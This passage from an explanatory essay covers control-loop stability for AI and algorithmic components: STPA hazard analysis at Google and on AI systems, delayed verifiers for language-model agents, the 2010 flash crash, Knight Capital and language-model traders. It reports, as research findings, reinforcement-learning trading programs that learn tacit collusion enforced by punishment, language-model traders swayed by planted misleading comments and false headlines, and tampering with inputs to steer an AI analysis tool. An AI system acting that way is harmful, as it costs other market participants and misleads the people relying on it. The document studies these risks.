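The results in *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) are more mixed. Participants who used STPA to analyse safety-critical software scored 12% higher on effectiveness than those who used FMEA and 21% higher than those who used fault trees. Both differences were statistically significant. But STPA was the slowest method, taking 22 minutes longer on average than FMEA, and participants did not find it significantly easier to use or understand. So the experiment supports the claim that STPA finds more but contradicts the claim that it saves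 time. Perhaps STPA takes longer on a short exercise but saves work on a large system, where engineers would otherwise find design flaws late and have to rebuild.

Google has tried STPA on a larger scale. Falzone and Thomas wrote up its first pilot in 2021. According to Mylius, they found that two engineers working part-time for five months identified defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The result is encouraging for so little effort, but the number of preventable incidents is a judgement about what would have happened, and Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

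In a 2024 USENIX article, Google engineers describe an outage much like the overflowing tank. An automatic program trims the computing quota of any service that consistently uses less than its allowance. In 2021 it received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low. Working as designed, it calculated a quota well below what the service needed. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it sent no alert that a cut was pending. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage.

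The engineers had put a lot of work into the program's decision rule and understood its feedback less well. They found the same imbalance in other systems they analysed. They tell this story with hindsight, so it is a better illustration of the method than a test of it. They also report that analyses of some of Google's most complex systems took engineer-weeks each and found hundreds of scenarios before any had caused an outage, though nobody knows how many would have. Still, Google kept using the method after the pilot. According to Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, in *STPA for Software Workshop*, Google engineer Ruben Barroso has spent five years applying STPA and its counterpart for accident investigation to dozens of critical internal systems.

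### Three AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three very different AI systems. The first is a linear regression model in the Netherlands that warns of sepsis in premature infants before doctors suspect it. The second, in Canada, uses reinforcement learning to set the insulin doses of an artificial pancreas without a human in the loop. The third is a group of text-to-image generators that artists use for storyboards. STPA's four steps worked for all three systems, but the researchers had to adapt them.

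The analyses covered a wider range of losses, including loss of patient privacy for the sepsis model and loss of creativity for the image generators. The boundary of each system included the way people develop and use the model. A boundary around the model alone would have been of little use, because developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns.

An AI component's role in the control structure can change while its software stays the same. A sepsis alarm, for example, is advisory if physicians may ignore it, but becomes the controller if the hospital requires them to act on it.

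The table of unsafe control actions needed the least change, although whether an action was unsafe often depended more on people and organisations than on timing. Some entries described coordination problems, such as developers receiving incomplete safety requirements or having no time to meet them before a launch.

Rismani and colleagues added a class of loss scenario that they consider specific to AI, in which a system's capabilities change through retraining, updates or wider use, and the safeguards no longer fit. At the waterworks, suppose the old model always filled the tank at 40 cubic metres an hour, which is safe with a 30-minute reading. The vendor then replaces it with a model that has learned to fill the tank quickly while electricity is cheap. The tank starts to overflow, even though the new model may score better on every benchmark. The cause lies partly in the coupling and partly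 in the change of model, and an analysis done before the update would miss it.

The three cases show that STPA can be applied to AI, but not that it works better than the alternatives. Rismani carried out the analyses, her co-authors reviewed them, and she checked the hazards against published research and with experts, but the team did not run a second method for comparison. None of the three systems was an agent like those that now write code or use tools, though researchers have since applied STPA to such agents.

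### Analysts, probabilities and cost

Two competent analysts can get different results from the same system because each has to decide what counts as a loss, where the system ends and which controllers to include. An analyst who left management out of the waterworks diagram would not have examined the evening cap or found the second scenario. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. This would catch some omissions, but not those that everyone makes.

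STPA also doesn't produce probabilities. The town can use it to find that a late reading and an averaged pressure are both dangerous, but not to decide which to fix if it can afford only one. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available for frontier AI, where data are sparse and numerical estimates for unprecedented events can be misleading. Leveson and Thomas cite an aviation case that gives this some support. The maker of an aircraft battery had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

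But a bad estimate is a reason to make a better one, and someone still has to decide where to spend the money. The two kinds of analysis can be combined. The figure of three overflows in five fast fills came from adding numbers to a scenario found with STPA. The town could multiply that rate by the number of fast fills in a year to estimate yearly overflows.

The third limit is how much of experts' time the method takes. Thomas estimates that proper training takes about 40 hours of hands-on instruction. For the insulin system, Rismani met with two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, she conducted eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. Google is adapting the method to make it more practical for commercial software, as two of its engineers explain in Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*.

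### Language models as analysts

Much of the work in STPA is filling in tables, which language models do quickly. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues built free software that uses language models for several of the steps (*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, 2025). They tested it on real analyses by engineers and researchers, and report that the models completed the tasks with high accuracy.

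Such a tool is itself a component in a control loop. It can cite a safety standard that does not exist or write a constraint too vague to test, and engineers may then build on the result. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) therefore applied STPA to their own tool. The controllers in this analysis include the language model, a set of automatic checks and the engineer in charge. The hazards they found include an engineer emailing a report while the checks still show errors, and someone tampering with a system description to steer the analysis.

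They used these hazards to derive eight rules for running the tool, such as logging every call to the model and blocking the release of a report with unresolved errors. They also used 20 adversarial prompts to test 21 more rules, which cover what the tool writes. These rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference.

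When AI models did the analysis, its quality depended heavily on their capability. When given the tool's design, a pair of strong models arrived at 18 of the 21 rules about content and all eight of the other rules. A weaker pair arrived at 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. The scoring is rough, however. A program searched the output for set phrases, and a language model acting as a second judge agreed with it only modestly (a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Tetteh and colleagues also report that one of their early results disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings.

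The tool does a good job of keeping the model from overlooking a type of unsafe control action. It creates four slots for every command in the control structure, one for each type, and the model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. But the model also writes the control structure. If the model leaves out the evening cap, the tool creates no slots for it, and the table looks just as complete.

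Language models can make it easier to compare several analysts, since a tool can run the same analysis on different models. The tool's first version measured total disagreement between models because they used different names for the same controllers. Matching items by meaning instead of by shared words raised measured agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points, so at least some of the disagreement between analysts is only about wording.

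A hazard analysis that is easy to generate still takes a skilled engineer's time to review. Across models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 possible unsafe control actions per system, and an engineer has to judge whether each one is real and whether any are missing. After a hundred plausible entries, the engineer may check the rest less carefully, much like the pump operator who has accepted four hundred good recommendations in a row.

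## How gain, delay and identical copies make a loop unstable

A hazard analysis can show that a late correction is dangerous, but not how much delay is too much. For simple loops, control theory gives an exact condition for stability, which depends on the gain, the delay and the number of controllers acting at once.

### One controller with late readings

Suppose a controller tries to hold the water in a tank at a target level. The error, $e_t$, is the number of centimetres by which the water is below the target at step $t$. At each step the controller corrects a fixed share $a$ of the error in its latest reading, which is $d$ steps old:

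$$e_{t+1} = e_t - a\,e_{t-d}$$

Here $a$ is the gain. In the third town's tank, with half-hour steps, a gain of 0.8 means pumping an extra 3.2 cubic metres an hour for each centimetre of shortfall.

The loop is stable if the error dies out from any starting point, which happens only if

$$0 < a < 2\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2d+1)}\right).$$

In *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, Matsunaga (1999) gives the same condition in terms of a cosine and credits it to earlier work, including a 1976 paper in a population biology journal.

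| Delay in steps ($d$) | Gain must be below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.285 |
| 10 | 0.15 |

For long delays the ceiling is close to $\pi/(2d+1)$, so doubling the delay roughly halves the gain the loop can tolerate.

The case $d = 1$ takes only a quadratic equation. Try a solution in which every step multiplies the error by the same number $z$, so that $e_t = z^t$. Substituting this into $e_{t+1} = e_t - a\,e_{t-1}$ and dividing by $z^{t-1}$ gives

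$$z^2 - z + a = 0, \qquad z = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1-4a}}{2}.$$

The error dies out if both solutions are smaller than 1 in size. If $a$ is between 0 and 1/4, both are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the error shrinks without oscillating. If $a$ is above 1/4, the solutions are complex conjugates. Their product is $a$, which is also the square of their common size, so each has size $\sqrt{a}$. The error then oscillates, and each step multiplies the size of the swings by $\sqrt{a}$, so they shrink if $a$ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the error can repeat forever as 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0. If $a$ is zero or negative, one solution is at least 1, so the error never dies out.

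For longer delays, the equation becomes $z^d(1-z) = a$. At the ceiling, $z$ has magnitude 1 and angle $\pi/(2d+1)$. Each step advances the oscillation by that angle, so a full cycle takes $4d+2$ steps.

Now the gain is fixed at 0.8, and the water starts 10 centimetres below the target, where it has been for some time. Negative numbers mean the water is above the target.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
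|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d=0$ | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $d=1$ | 10 | 2 | −6 | −7.6 | −2.8 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.9 | −1.5 |
| $d=2$ | 10 | 2 | −6 | −14 | −15.6 | −10.8 | 0.4 | 12.9 | 21.5 |

The controller is the same in all three rows. With a delay of two steps, it adds 8 centimetres of water three times before a reading shows that the level has moved. It then overcorrects in the other direction, and the swings keep growing. Anyone who tested this controller on a simulator with instant readings would see only the behaviour in the first row.

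More frequent readings do not help if each one still arrives an hour late. With a reading every five minutes and the same pumping rule, the gain per step falls to 0.133, but the delay is now 12 steps, which lowers the ceiling to 0.126. A faster controller would have the same problem, because the delay is in the feedback.

The town could lower the gain instead, but this would leave a larger lasting error. If the town uses enough extra water to lower the tank by 1 centimetre per step, the error settles at $1/a$ centimetres, which is 1.25 centimetres at a gain of 0.8 (with no delay) and 5 centimetres at a gain of 0.2. A lower gain also means the controller takes longer to correct a large error, which is a drawback for a grid operator who has only minutes to relieve an overloaded line.

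### Adding copies

Suppose several pumping stations fill the same tank, and each has its own copy of a controller with a gain of 0.3 and a delay of one step. All the copies respond to the same shortfall, so their gains add up. With $N$ copies the loop becomes

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - 0.3N\,e_{t-1},$$

and the ceiling for the combined gain is still 1.

| Copies | Combined gain | Size of the swings after each step |
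|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | × 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.6 | × 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.9 | × 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.2 | × 1.10 |

The loop is stable with three copies, but with four, the swings double in size about every four hours. If each copy were tested alone, all four would get identical results and pass any stability test by a wide margin.

The town would have some warning if it watched the whole tank. The swings take about 35 minutes to halve with one station and more than six hours with three. Slow settling suggests that the combined gain is near its ceiling, but tests of a single station wouldn't show the slowdown.

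Controllers don't have to be identical to destabilise a loop together. Four different products with gains of 0.3 would have the same combined gain as four copies, and the gains of different firms' trading programs also add up when the programs respond to the same price. Copies make the problem more likely because a vendor can install them quickly and they tend to respond in the same direction at the same time. Copies in forty separate towns cannot destabilise one another in this way because each acts on its own tank, although they can all make the same mistake, which is a separate risk.

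Staggering the delays allows slightly more gain than giving every controller the average delay. *A Note on Asymptotic Stability Conditions for Delay Difference Equations* (Kaewong, Lenbury and Niamsup, 2005) gives the exact limit for equal corrections with evenly spaced delays. Three controllers with delays of one, two and three steps can each have a gain of up to 0.236. If all three had a delay of two steps, the limit would be 0.206 each, and if all three had the shortest delay, one step, it would be 0.333.

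A more effective remedy is to divide the gain by the number of copies. Each controller then has to know how many others are running, and someone has to update that number whenever a station opens or closes.

### Language models with a slow verifier

In some systems, several language-model agents discuss a question while a verifier checks their answers. The verifier needs time to look things up, so its corrections may refer to answers the agents have already changed. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (Itkin, 2026) models this as a delayed correction loop.

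Each agent in the model holds a belief expressed as a number. In every round the agents move towards their neighbours' beliefs, and the verifier pushes them towards the truth, based on what they believed $d$ rounds ago. Faulty agents exert a constant pull in the wrong direction. If influence between agents is mutual, the equations for the network separate into independent loops. Leaving out the faulty agents' pull, each has the form

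$$x_{t+1} = r\,x_t - a\,x_{t-d}.$$

When $r = 1$, this loop is the same as the tank's. Some agents hold the correct answer throughout, and connecting the others to them more strongly can lower $r$, which allows stronger correction. With a delay of two rounds, the upper limit on $a$ rises from 0.62 at $r = 1$ to 0.78 at $r = 0.5$. But if the agents' messages to each other arrive as late as the verifier's corrections, the two gains add up, as they do for the pumping stations.

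A stable group can still settle on a wrong answer because the faulty agents keep biasing the result. Stronger verification reduces the remaining error but brings the loop closer to oscillating.

Itkin then put real language models into such a loop. Agents estimated eight quantities with known values. In each round, an outside program calculated a correction from an agent's earlier estimate and the true value, then gave the agent that correction and its peers' estimates. The prompt told agents to follow the correction and their peers, and not to use outside knowledge. The main comparison used a gain of 0.5 at two delays, labelled 1 and 6, with 24 runs per model at each delay.

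At the longer delay, the estimates overshot the true value in 96% to 100% of runs for five of the six models, and in 58% for the sixth. At the shorter delay, they overshot in at most 4% of runs.

The June version of the study used the delays as labelled, but in a September revision Itkin reported that the program had counted one step too many, so the true delays were 0 and 5. The main comparison still holds. A gain of 0.5 is stable with no delay, where the ceiling is 2, and unstable with a delay of five, where the ceiling is 0.285. But because of the miscount, the June version also wrongly described a gain of 1.5 as unstable at the shorter delay. With no delay, that gain multiplies the error by −0.5 at each step, so the error changes sign every time but dies out.

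These runs show that language models can pass on a delayed correction and overshoot as a result. The experiment imposed the correction rule that the theory assumes, so it does not establish that real deployments are unstable. A verifier's comment such as "this figure looks wrong, check the source" may lead to a large correction, a small one or none, and nobody has measured the gain of such a verifier. Each run also recorded only 22 states, too few to distinguish a lasting oscillation from one that would have died out.

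A larger experiment in the revision came closer to ordinary fact-checking. Three agents answered 400 factual questions alongside four peers that always gave wrong answers. The verifier, another instance of the same model, corrected them either at once or five rounds late. The agents answered correctly about as often with the delay as without it (61% and 60% on one set of questions, 79% and 78% on the other). The results did not show whether the delay made the answers fluctuate more or less, mainly because the agents often declined to answer.

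The June version argued that fact-checking loops cannot oscillate, since an error measured as distance from the truth cannot go below zero. The revision gives a counterexample. With a one-step delay, a steady push towards error and a cap on the size of each correction, the error can cycle through 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 indefinitely. The paper's title therefore claims more than its evidence supports, but there is no general reason to think fact-checking loops are immune to oscillation.

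### Tools, adaptation and changes of strategy

So far the gain and delay have been fixed, but an AI agent can change both while it is running. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) describe how these changes affect the loop.

- Calling a tool takes time, so it adds delay. So do reasoning and looking up information.
- Adapting its own parameters makes the controller change over time, so a test result from Monday may not describe the controller on Friday.
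- Switching strategies replaces one controller with another, and each switch can disturb the process.

A control loop can become unstable when the agent switches too quickly between two strategies, even if each strategy is stable on its own. In one of Eslami and Yu's simulations, the theory required an average of at least 1.3 seconds between switches, and the simulated system became unstable close to that value. With more delay, the agent had to switch less often to stay stable.

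They combine the three effects into what they call a stability budget:

$$\lambda = \gamma - L_\theta\rho - \beta\bar\tau - \frac{\ln \nu}{\tau_a}$$

The starting amount, $\gamma$, is the rate at which the loop would settle without any of these effects. The agent spends it by adapting at rate $\rho$, by acting with a total delay of up to $\bar\tau$, and by switching every $\tau_a$ seconds on average. The constants $L_\theta$ and $\beta$ measure how sensitive the loop is to adaptation and delay, and $\nu$ limits how much a single switch can raise the measure of error used in the proof. If anything remains in the budget, the loop is stable. These are the figures for two simulations:

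| | Settles | Diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Cost of delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Remaining budget | 0.217 | −4.662 |

The two cases are a weak test of the formula because they are so far apart. In the second, adaptation alone uses more than four times the whole budget, so the simulation doesn't show several individually tolerable effects adding up to an intolerable total. The experiment on switching and delay is better evidence for that. A negative budget also means only that this method cannot guarantee a loop's stability, not that the loop is unstable. The constants are easy to calculate for a small simulated system but hard to estimate for a language model.

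Under this budget, a better model could make a loop worse by adding delay. Suppose an upgraded model gives more accurate answers but reasons for longer, raising the delay from two steps to three. In the tank's loop, the ceiling on gain would fall from 0.62 to 0.45. A loop with a gain of 0.5 would then start to oscillate unless the improvement in accuracy also lowered the gain enough.

Eslami and Yu analyse only one agent, but point out that the parts of the budget may belong to different agents. If one agent adapts the parameters and another chooses the strategy, neither can check the total alone. Eslami and Yu propose that the agents share the budget or that a supervisor regulate both agents. An agent can also limit switching by requiring clear evidence that a new strategy is better before adopting it.

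### Treating model error as a disturbance

A common design avoids some of these problems by keeping the language model out of the fast loop. The model sets targets or limits every few seconds or minutes, and a conventional controller that engineers can prove stable runs the fast loop. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) recommends this design and describes the model's faults in familiar engineering terms. It treats a slow answer as a delay, a failed call as a lost message after which the controller keeps its previous setting, and a hallucination (a plausible but wrong output) as a disturbance of limited size.

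To make the last of these precise, they write the model's chosen setting as the ideal setting plus an error, and assume a known limit on how often errors above a given size occur. They also assume that a small error changes the controller's commands only slightly. If limited disturbances to the underlying loop cause only limited deviations, a property called input-to-state stability, the model cannot push the process arbitrarily far from where it should be. In the tank, for example, if the model's target is never wrong by more than 2 centimetres and the fast loop tracks it without delay or overshoot, the water ends up within 2 centimetres of the ideal level.

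The limit on the error is the weak point, because hallucination, as Du and Chan write, "is not yet a bounded disturbance". A model can give a wrong answer a high probability, so its stated probabilities don't reveal its error rate. A small change in its input can also produce a completely different answer. A model that confuses metres with centimetres sets a target wrong by a factor of a hundred. Even a good statistical limit leaves exceptions. If 99.9% of the model's targets are within 2 centimetres and it sets one every half hour, it will exceed the limit about once every three weeks.

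Engineers can add a filter to the loop that rejects any target outside a safe range. This protection holds even if the model is inaccurate or malicious, as long as the filter works and every target in the range really is safe.

A range is not enough, though, if the model also adjusts the controller's gain or chooses between strategies, because switching between two settings can make the loop unstable even if each is acceptable on its own. An error that grows with the deviation also shouldn't be treated as a disturbance, because it changes the loop's gain. Suppose a model controls the tank directly with a delay of one step and an intended gain of 0.8, but overreacts by 30% whenever the water is off target. Its actual gain is 1.04, which is above the stability limit of 1. An analyst who recorded the overreaction as outside noise would wrongly conclude that the loop was stable.

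Du and Chan find that guarantees get weaker as the language model gets closer to the fast loop. The guarantees are strongest when a model writes control code that engineers verify before use, and weakest when it issues the actions itself. Du and Chan also find almost no stability proofs across the field for systems with a language model in the loop.

### Where the formula stops working

The formula for the tank assumes that doubling the error doubles the correction, however large the error gets. But a real pump has a top speed, and the tank has a rim. Itkin simulated a verifier whose corrections level off for large errors, and it began to oscillate close to the predicted gain. After that point the formula is a poor guide, because it predicts swings that grow without limit, whereas limits on the controller may hold them at a constant size.

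A stable loop can still cause an accident on its first swing. With a gain of 0.8 and a delay of one step, the water went from 10 centimetres below the target to 7.6 centimetres above it before settling. If the rim were 5 centimetres above the target, the tank would have overflowed. An unstable loop may do no harm if its swings stay within a few millimetres.

The formula also requires the error to be a number with a direction, such as too high or too low. Errors in water level, price and grid frequency meet this requirement, but errors in a patient's treatment or a change to a codebase usually don't. A language model may respond to two almost identical situations with entirely different actions, and then it has no single gain to measure. Errors that compound down a chain of agents also need a different calculation, because nothing returns to the first agent unless someone builds a path for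 it.

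## Trading: simple and learned algorithms in a shared market

Trading programs have placed orders without human approval for decades, so markets offer unusually good evidence on how a component's position affects risk. The controlled process is the market. Each program observes prices and trading volume, and its orders change both, so programs at rival firms are coupled even if nobody meant them to interact.

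### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC (futures) and the SEC (securities), reconstructed what happened in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. E-Minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt, and the buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. The company used a program that aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time".

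The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold contracts for long. They soon sold, often to one another, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster. The blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identified this as the positive feedback behind the crash. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By then buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of the morning's level.

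The program used trading volume to measure how much the market could absorb. That is a reasonable process model on most days, but here volume was rising while the buyers disappeared.

An illustrative calculation shows when such a loop runs away. Suppose other people's business accounts for $V$ contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands $k$ times in total before it reaches someone who keeps it. If the program sells $s_t$ contracts in minute $t$, its sales in the next minute are

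$$s_{t+1} = 0.09\,(V + k\,s_t).$$

The gain around the loop is $0.09k$. If $V$ is 10,000, the program should be selling 900 contracts a minute.

| Trades per contract sold ($k$) | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 989 | 989 |
| 5 | 900 | 1,305 | 1,487 | 1,569 | 1,606 | 1,636 |
| 12 | 900 | 1,872 | 2,922 | 4,056 | 5,280 | No limit |

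At $k=5$, sales settle at $1/(1-0.45)$, or about 1.8 times the intended rate. Above a $k$ of about 11, they keep growing. A longer delay would slow the growth but would not change this threshold, whereas the ceiling for the water tank does depend on delay. If two funds ran the same program, they would sell 18% of the volume between them, and the threshold would fall to about 5.6. Nobody has measured $k$ for that afternoon, and it must have changed from minute to minute. The real order was also finite, so sales could not have grown forever.

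At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon rose. The program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the halt, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while prices were recovering. The crash therefore required a shortage of buyers as well as fast selling. The halt seems to have given buyers time to return, although they might have come back anyway. Other long-term sellers also mattered, since the program accounted for less than half of all long-term sellers' combined net sales before the halt.

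Many trading firms' own systems also paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but together they made matters worse by removing the buyers from many individual stocks. Some orders could be filled only at "stub quotes", prices far from the market that dealers post to meet their obligation to quote, and a few shares traded at a penny or $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The five-second halt, by contrast, stopped buyers and sellers at the same time.

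The same fund company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with programs that factored in price, time and volume, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. The market may have been calmer that day, so the two sales aren't fully comparable. Still, the program used in May was about as simple as a trading program can be, and the danger came from its inputs and how fast it could sell. A more capable program might have detected that the buyers had gone.

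### Knight Capital and the missing limit

The 2010 program followed its instructions, but the accident at Knight Capital, a large US broker, began with a software error. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight was installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, which splits each customer order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that switched this old code on.

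The old code originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the code. When the market opened on August 1, 2012, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this feedback never reached the router. In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million.

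Nothing downstream could stop the orders automatically. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the router. Knight's main risk monitor relied on people to watch it, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the old code before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts. The engineers then misdiagnosed the problem and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so those servers began to run the old code too.

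A conventional failure analysis could have found the missing counter, so this accident is a weaker argument for STPA than the 2010 crash. The bug made the orders wrong, but the loss reached $460 million because the router could trade the firm's capital at great speed with no automatic limit. A sophisticated AI model or a few lines of faulty code could have done equal damage from that position.

### Programs that learn to hold back

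Newer trading programs learn their own rules by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether such programs would compete with one another. The simulated market has two informed traders who know what an asset will be worth at the end of each period. It also has noise traders, who place random orders, and investors who ignore the news and trade against the current price. A market maker sets the price from the flow of orders.

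Two informed traders want to buy an undervalued asset, but each trader's buying raises the price for both. In a simplified example, the asset is worth $12 more than its usual price, and each unit either of them buys raises the price by $1.

| | Units bought | Price rises by | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 and 4 | $8 | $16 and $16 |
| Both hold back | 3 and 3 | $6 | $18 and $18 |
| One breaks ranks | 4.5 and 3 | $7.50 | $20.25 and $13.50 |

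Both traders do better if both hold back, but each can gain by being the only one who doesn't. People might solve this problem with a secret agreement, but the programs in the experiment had no way to communicate. Each program kept a table of how profitable every order size had been in each situation. It usually chose the most profitable size and sometimes tried another at random, doing so less often as it learned.

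With little noise trading, the programs captured about three-quarters of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make, which put their profits about 10% above the competitive level. This fits the example, where three-quarters of the way from $16 to $18 is $17.50. To see how the programs sustained these profits, Dou and colleagues forced one of them to trade more aggressively for a single period. In the next period both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual, then gradually returned to smaller orders. They had learned to punish large price moves by trading aggressively, which deterred either program from placing larger orders.

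When the researchers removed the previous period's price from the programs' inputs but kept the learning method and the market the same, the extra profit fell to zero. This is some of the clearest experimental evidence that a component's position in a control loop can create or remove a harm.

But with a lot of noise trading, the programs held back for a different reason. When a large order did badly by chance, the program gave it a very low estimate and rarely tried it again, so the mistake remained. When one did well by chance, the estimate was too high, but the program kept placing such orders until experience corrected it. Over time the programs avoided large orders too much, and each profited because the other held back, without any punishment between them. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting programs' memory might deter the first kind of collusion but make the second worse.

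In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was none. The objection is strongest in the noisy market, where neither program responds to the other. It also matters legally, because competition authorities look for communication or shared intent. But whatever the behavior is called, in both cases prices reflected less information and other traders paid for the extra profits.

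It is less clear how quickly this could happen in practice. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, and Dou and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. But slow learning is only a limited safeguard, because firms can train programs in simulations before using them. A newer learning method can also be much faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) found that programs setting prices for two competing firms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. But that market had no noise in demand, and the punishments made undercutting the other firm unprofitable in only 36% of runs.

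### Language models reading the same news

Language models can trade alike without learning from one another, because they may have similar training and read the same headlines. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, recalls an older finding that well-designed market rules can produce efficient results even when programs bid at random within a budget. This works if the programs' mistakes are independent, but programs that run on the same model may make the same mistakes.

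Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how similar the models are. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and separated each model's orders into a response to the gap between price and fair value, and a remainder. If each remainder has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between models is $\rho$, the average remainder across $N$ models has variance

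$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2.$$

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, a single model had a variance of 0.021. With four models it would be about 0.013, and no number of models could bring it below 0.010. The remainders were more alike among more capable models, whether or not the same company had made them. This result is based on 21 pairs from only seven models, so it needs repeating with more models.

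Ross and colleagues then put models into a simulated market alongside noise traders. As models made up more of the traders, the price followed fair value more closely. The models that responded most strongly to a given gap did best, so higher gain helped in this market, which had almost no delay.

In a second version, every trader read eight comments each round that claimed the stated fair value was 25 to 30% too high. When all the traders were models, pricing errors were five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

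The experiment shows that shared misinformation can turn a stabilising influence into a harmful one, but it gives less support to the claim in the title. The misleading comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so part of the effect may come from the models following that instruction. Each simulated market contained only one family of models, so the experiment didn't test how similarity between different models affects prices. The price also depended on the average order rather than the total, so extra traders could not raise the combined gain as extra pumping stations did.

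In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested three more recent models with fake news. All three sold their whole position after one false headline. The models also sold everything when given the text of a real hoax, a press release that cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. In a simulated market with 400 agents that decided as these models did, one false headline caused a crash in every run. Without false news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a simulated crash like that of 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%.

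A basic program that sells on bad news would probably react to the same false headline by selling, as human investors did in 2000. A better model could check the story against other sources first, but it would need access to those sources and time to read them.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports that language models in Federal Reserve experiments herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. This finding is compatible with the results above because herding means following other traders, whereas the models in the misinformation experiments reached the same conclusion from the same text. Thousands of copies of a model can therefore sell at the same moment even if each one ignores what other traders do.

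Simulations can't show how likely this is in a real market, because the researchers choose how many agents trade, how much each one owns, how far an order moves the price and whether anyone steps in to buy. The retail broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by AI agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena, but that number doesn't show how much money the accounts control or which models the agents use. The survey found no study that had applied existing measures of herding to live trading by AI agents. A fall in AI companies' share prices can't replace such a study, because it doesn't show who or what placed the orders.

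Nonetheless, the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could set off a market meltdown, according to Wang and Saxena. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, and the International Monetary Fund both warned in 2024 that AI could make trading more correlated. The mechanism these warnings describe is plausible. *Agentic Trading* (2026), another survey, also treats crashes caused by similar AI strategies as plausible, but doesn't report that one has happened.

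### Limits on the loop

Regulators can limit these risks without knowing how a trading program works. Circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large price move, interrupt the feedback for everyone. The market-wide breakers in place in 2010 did not trip during the crash. Within months, US regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any of the largest stocks whose price moved 10% in five minutes. A later system, Limit Up-Limit Down, blocks trades outside a moving price band and can also pause trading. Under market-wide rules adopted after the crash, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts all US stock trading for 15 minutes.

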